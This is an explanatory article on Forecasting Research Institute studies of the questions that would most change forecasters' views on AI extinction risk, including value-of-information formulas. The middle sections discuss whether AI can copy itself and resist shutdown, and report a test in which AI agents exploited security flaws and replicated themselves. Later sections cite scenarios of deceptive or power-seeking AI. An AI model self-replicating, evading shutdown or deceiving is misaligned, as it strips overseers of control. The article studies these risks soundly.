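The best crux for bringing the two sides together was the question about an evaluator. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every worried participant with every sceptic. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be 21.5 points apart once they knew the answer, a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If someone believes the risk is 0.1%, they can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%, even if the risk is zero in every other case. Confident people therefore have to consider a large change in their views unlikely, even when they're wrong.

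Participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Very little that happens by 2030 will be decisive for someone who expects this in 2450.

There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a single question with a large effect would be surprising, because people who knew of one would probably disagree less already. But several answers together might have a larger effect than any one alone. Participants judged each crux separately, so the project didn't measure what they would think if, say, an evaluator's finding came in the same year as a major war.

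### Has an evaluator found that AI can replicate and resist shutdown?

The evaluator crux is whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group will conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The sceptics had little patience for theoretical arguments about dangerous AI, but this would be a demonstration. The worried group thought it quite likely, and would be somewhat reassured if years went by without it.

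This question would also help show which group forecasts better. A "yes" would favour the worried group's forecast by 25 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics' by 1.3 to 1. The average shift is 12 points, three times that for the question about Bostrom.

Partial evidence already exists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a test in which AI agents found security flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied themselves in 88% of attempts. The whole attack worked about 37% of the time. This result makes the full finding more plausible but doesn't establish it, because the agents had ready-made tools to help with the copying and the success rates cover only breaking in and copying. The crux requires an AI to get its own resources and survive attempts to shut it down.

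What counts as replication determines how hard the finding is to reach. An AI that starts a new copy on an ordinary rented server whenever someone turns off the old one is much less impressive than an AI that can break into secure data centres and run there undetected.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides may have pictured different things when they read the same question. A worried person might imagine an AI holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic might imagine a system that technically passes a laboratory test. If a system like that produced a "yes", the sceptic might see no reason to become ten times as worried, despite having promised to update.

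### Calculating the value of information

Karger says the evaluator crux had a low "value of information" for the sceptics, although it would change their estimate so much. The value of information is the average improvement in a person's log score on the main question from learning the answer to the crux. Let $U$ be the disaster and $C$ the crux. For a change of belief from $p$ to $r$, the size of the update is

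$$D(r, p) = r \ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

and the value of information weights the two possible updates by how likely they are:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\, D\big(P(U|C),\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\, D\big(P(U|\text{not } C),\, P(U)\big)$$

The result is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI divides it by the most that any question could be worth to that person. This maximum is the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the disaster will happen:

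$$\text{maximum} = -P(U)\ln P(U) - \big(1-P(U)\big)\ln\big(1-P(U)\big)$$

A sceptic who gives the evaluator's finding a 1% chance, and would put the risk at 1% with it and 0.1% without it, has an overall estimate of 0.109%. For them, the question's value of information is about 0.00014, or 1.6% of the value of an oracle, which is the maximum at about 0.0085. If they gave the finding a 10% chance and kept the same two conditional estimates, the share would be nearly 8%. So a question can have a low value either because the answer would barely change someone's estimate or because they are sure they already know it.

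The median value of a person's own best question was 5.3% of an oracle's in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics, but the best question usually differed from person to person.

### Asking experts for better questions

FRI's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), used the same measure to test a way of producing questions. It reports interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named an event, often for 2030, that would change this probability, then a later event that would change it again, and so on. This chain of events is the "conditional tree" of the title. A writing team turned the events into 75 precise questions.

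Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers to the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 and roughly 20 minutes on each one that passed this screening. For comparison, they also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, with a p-value of 0.025. Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

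The table shows how informative some of the 2030 questions were, as a share of the maximum. The last question is from the forecasting websites. Eleven experts also helped with the judging, though each saw only some of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: superforecasters | Share of maximum | Chance: experts | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
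| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| A leading AI system behaves deceptively in a costly incident | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |

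Both groups ranked first for 2030 the question about AI blocking people from voting, travelling or using their money. Its thresholds are high, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Two of the popular questions, about chess and AI-made films, scored 0.00%.

The samples are so small that one answer can change the results substantially. One superforecaster gave the top event a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question was worth 25% of an oracle. Without their answer, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the advantage of the interview questions would fall from nine times to about six. No difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant.

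The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had already picked most of them for seeming informative. The popular questions were chosen only for their popularity, and people often like a question because it's interesting in itself. The best questions from a long search therefore beat questions that nobody had chosen for being informative, but this doesn't mean that the average question from an expert interview is nine times as good.

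The questions may not be nine times as informative for everyone, because all eight judges had been on the sceptical side of FRI's earlier project. The experts rated only two of the popular questions. One of these, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, was worth 4.2% of the maximum to them, which is more than any 2030 question in the table was worth to either group. The same question was worth 0.14% to the superforecasters.

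For the experts, 2030 may be too early. They found questions for 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63%). They cared most about whether anyone would have built an aligned general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters saw little difference between the earlier and later questions.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked about combinations of events, which the earlier project had not done. Seven of the superforecasters considered four events together: AI restricting people's basic freedoms, feasible extinction-level pathogens, an AI causing over a million deaths without an effective response, and developers shutting down an expensive AI because it had sought power. If all four happened, their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' existing average of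 17%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Several answers together could therefore change the superforecasters' minds far more than one answer could.

All these figures are people's predictions about their own future opinions, and nobody yet knows whether they will react as they said. FRI proposes to check as the answers arrive in 2030. One reason for doubt already is that two of the seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the chance of extinction about fourfold between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey on combinations the following year, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. In about three-quarters of their answers on the 2030 interview questions, the superforecasters had expected even a "yes" to raise their estimates by at most half.
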